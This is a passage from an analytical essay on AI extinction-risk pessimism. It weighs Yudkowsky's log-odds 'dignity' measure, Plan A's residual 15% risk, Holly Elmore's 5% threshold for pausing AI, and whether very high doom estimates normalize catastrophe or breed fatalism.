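Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival, so any plan that improves the chance of survival adds dignity, including plans that pessimists oppose. Someone who thought Plan A would raise that chance from 0.5% to 85% should credit it with about 10 bits of dignity. That would make it one of the most dignified projects in history, even with a 15% chance of killing everyone.

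But the measure doesn't imply that a 15% risk is good enough. Raising the chance of survival from 85% to 99% would earn another 4.1 bits, and further improvements would earn more without limit, so someone who cared only about bits would never have a reason to call the remaining risk acceptable.

A pessimist who scores plans by log-odds can also subtract the harm a plan does. If Plan A made a halt less likely by getting people used to high risks, that would lower its score just as a technical flaw would. A pessimist can therefore condemn a plan for normalizing catastrophe and still measure plans by log-odds. But the objection is then a prediction about politics, and the pessimist would have to withdraw it if the plan turned out to make a halt more likely, as Soares hoped.

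### A limit on the risk anyone may impose

Yudkowsky and Soares now demand a halt rather than asking governments to tolerate catastrophe, and this is their best reply to the charge that they make it seem normal.

However, the demand doesn't follow from the 2022 stance alone. By Yudkowsky's measure, the best action is whichever most improves humanity's odds, and MIRI's leaders think that is a halt. If they became convinced that a halt was impossible and that Plan A would leave only a 15% risk, then by the same measure they should support Plan A. Someone who believes that nobody may impose a 15% risk of extinction on others could support Plan A's slowdown, but would still object to anyone building superintelligence at that level of risk.

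Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, holds a view of this kind. In *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024), she wrote that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe seemed more than enough to justify trying to pause AI, and that differences above that level generally shouldn't affect what people do. Her threshold doesn't depend on near-certain failure. She gave a 10–15% chance that nothing very bad would happen even without intervention, and saw no conflict with her work.

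If the 5% refers to extinction, the earlier comparison between extinction risk and the yearly deaths that AI might prevent supports her. Removing the whole risk would justify a delay of more than six years, and removing half of it would justify just over three. Someone who thinks a pause would remove very little of the risk could therefore accept her 5% figure and still reject her conclusion.

Elmore argued more from what developers have a right to do. She thought most people don't want AI to radically disrupt their world, so people who want to gamble on improving it have no right to impose the gamble on everyone. Governments already act on this idea in less important cases. For example, they require clean kitchens even though any one sandwich from a dirty kitchen probably won't poison anybody.

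### Rising estimates of doom

Elmore thought that estimates of doom had crept upward, and used herself as an example. In 2023 she gave a 20–40% chance of the worst outcomes, among which she counted societal collapse and vast suffering as well as extinction. By November 2024 her sense of the risk was closer to 60%. She attributed the rise partly to AI progress and political events, but mainly to having felt scared and powerless every day in between. She suspected the same had happened to others who had lived with the fear for longer.

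This is one person's account, and neither Soares's nor Yudkowsky's estimates have climbed in the same way. But if some pessimists raise their estimates out of fear, they will also find it easier to praise any plan that offers better odds than near-certain death.

Elmore also suggested a political explanation. She thought many people in AI safety were strong libertarians who disliked restricting technology, so they needed AI to be uniquely dangerous before they could justify controlling it. If she is right, extreme pessimism can have a normalizing effect that the four earlier arguments don't cover. People who hear that AI must be stopped because it will almost certainly kill everyone may infer that a 10% or 20% risk would not be reason enough to stop it.

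A commenter who had spent several years around the AI safety community disagreed, having often heard people say that a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of extinction justified taking AI very seriously. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, had put the chance at 10%, and Scott Alexander, who sympathizes with libertarianism, had put it at 20–25%. The commenter cited an essay in which Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued that a 1% chance was enough to justify working on the problem. Nanda replied that he had written it because many people were arguing for a far stronger claim than they needed, which gives Elmore some support.

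These examples show that many people take moderate risks seriously, but not whether those people would support a pause. Someone can devote a career to reducing a 10% risk and still think companies should be free to take it.

### Using the limit

A limit on acceptable risk helps most if the forecast improves. Suppose new research persuaded pessimists that the chance of extinction had fallen from 99% to 15%. Listeners who had learned to oppose AI because death was nearly certain might reasonably conclude that the emergency was over. Someone with a 5% limit could say that the risk was still three times what they would accept.

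MIRI seems to have such a limit, although Yudkowsky's 2022 post didn't state one. MIRI argues that only a halt avoids an unacceptably large risk, which implies that a small enough risk would be acceptable. It has also said that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, and that humanity should build it once people know how to do so safely. Someone applying that principle would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

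A simple limit on risk doesn't help much if, as Kokotajlo believes, every available option exceeds it. But people who create a risk are in a different position from those who reduce it. A company that builds superintelligence with a 15% chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on the world, whereas a government that cuts the risk from 50% to 15% by forcing racing companies to slow down is reducing a risk those companies created.

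Under Plan A, governments would slow the race now and let companies build superintelligence later. Someone with a 5% limit on risk could therefore support the slowdown but oppose building superintelligence in 2040 unless the estimated risk had fallen below 5%. This would keep most of the plan's benefits without treating its remaining risk as acceptable.

### How people react to high estimates

If stating a 99% chance of extinction makes people support strict limits on AI, the stance does less to normalize catastrophe than its critics might fear, but the charge of fatalism is stronger if people become resigned or dismissive instead.

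MIRI expected bluntness to work, partly because it thought audiences were numb to ordinary political language and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. It gave no data for this. It also said it was hard to measure which interviews and articles were effective, and it asked supporters to report what happened when people came across its material.

Elmore expected exaggerated urgency to put people off, because she thought someone who keeps announcing the apocalypse eventually sounds like a street preacher. She based this on her own experience. She also claimed that people don't want radical disruption, but cited US polls for this only in general terms.

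Timothy B. Lee, a writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. His reaction suggests that higher numbers would do little to persuade some skeptics. The climate experiment described earlier also fits Elmore's worry, although its gloomy message didn't say that failure was almost certain.

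The response to COVID-19 is some evidence that people will accept severe restrictions without expecting near-certain death. Mowshowitz noted that governments closed businesses and kept people at home over a low single-digit chance of dying. The comparison is limited because people could see the disease killing others, whereas an AI catastrophe might give no such warning.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling randomly chosen groups that experts put the chance of extinction at 5%, 50% or 99%, then asking everyone whether they support the same proposed halt. If MIRI's view is right, support will be highest in the 99% group. If people become fatalistic, support will fall as the stated risk approaches certainty. If Elmore's view is right, a 5% risk will be enough for most people to support the halt.

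The researchers should also ask participants how much extinction risk a company should be allowed to impose to build a beneficial technology. If the 99% group allowed a higher risk than the 5% group, the stance would be normalizing catastrophe, even if it also increased support for a halt. A poll about only the halt would not detect this effect.

### What a speaker would have to say

Pessimists can avoid most of the charge that they normalize catastrophe. They should make their forecast conditional on what people do, so that nobody can use it as an excuse for doing nothing. When they compare a plan with near-certain death, they should also compare it with not building superintelligence. They should not extend their praise for someone who reduces the risk to those who create it. And they should state the highest risk that anyone may impose on others, even if current estimates are far above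 it.

Someone who shared Yudkowsky's forecast and Elmore's limit could say that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that building it would be wrong even at a 5% risk. They could gladly help carry out a plan that cut the risk to 15% and still try to stop anyone from building superintelligence while the risk was that high.
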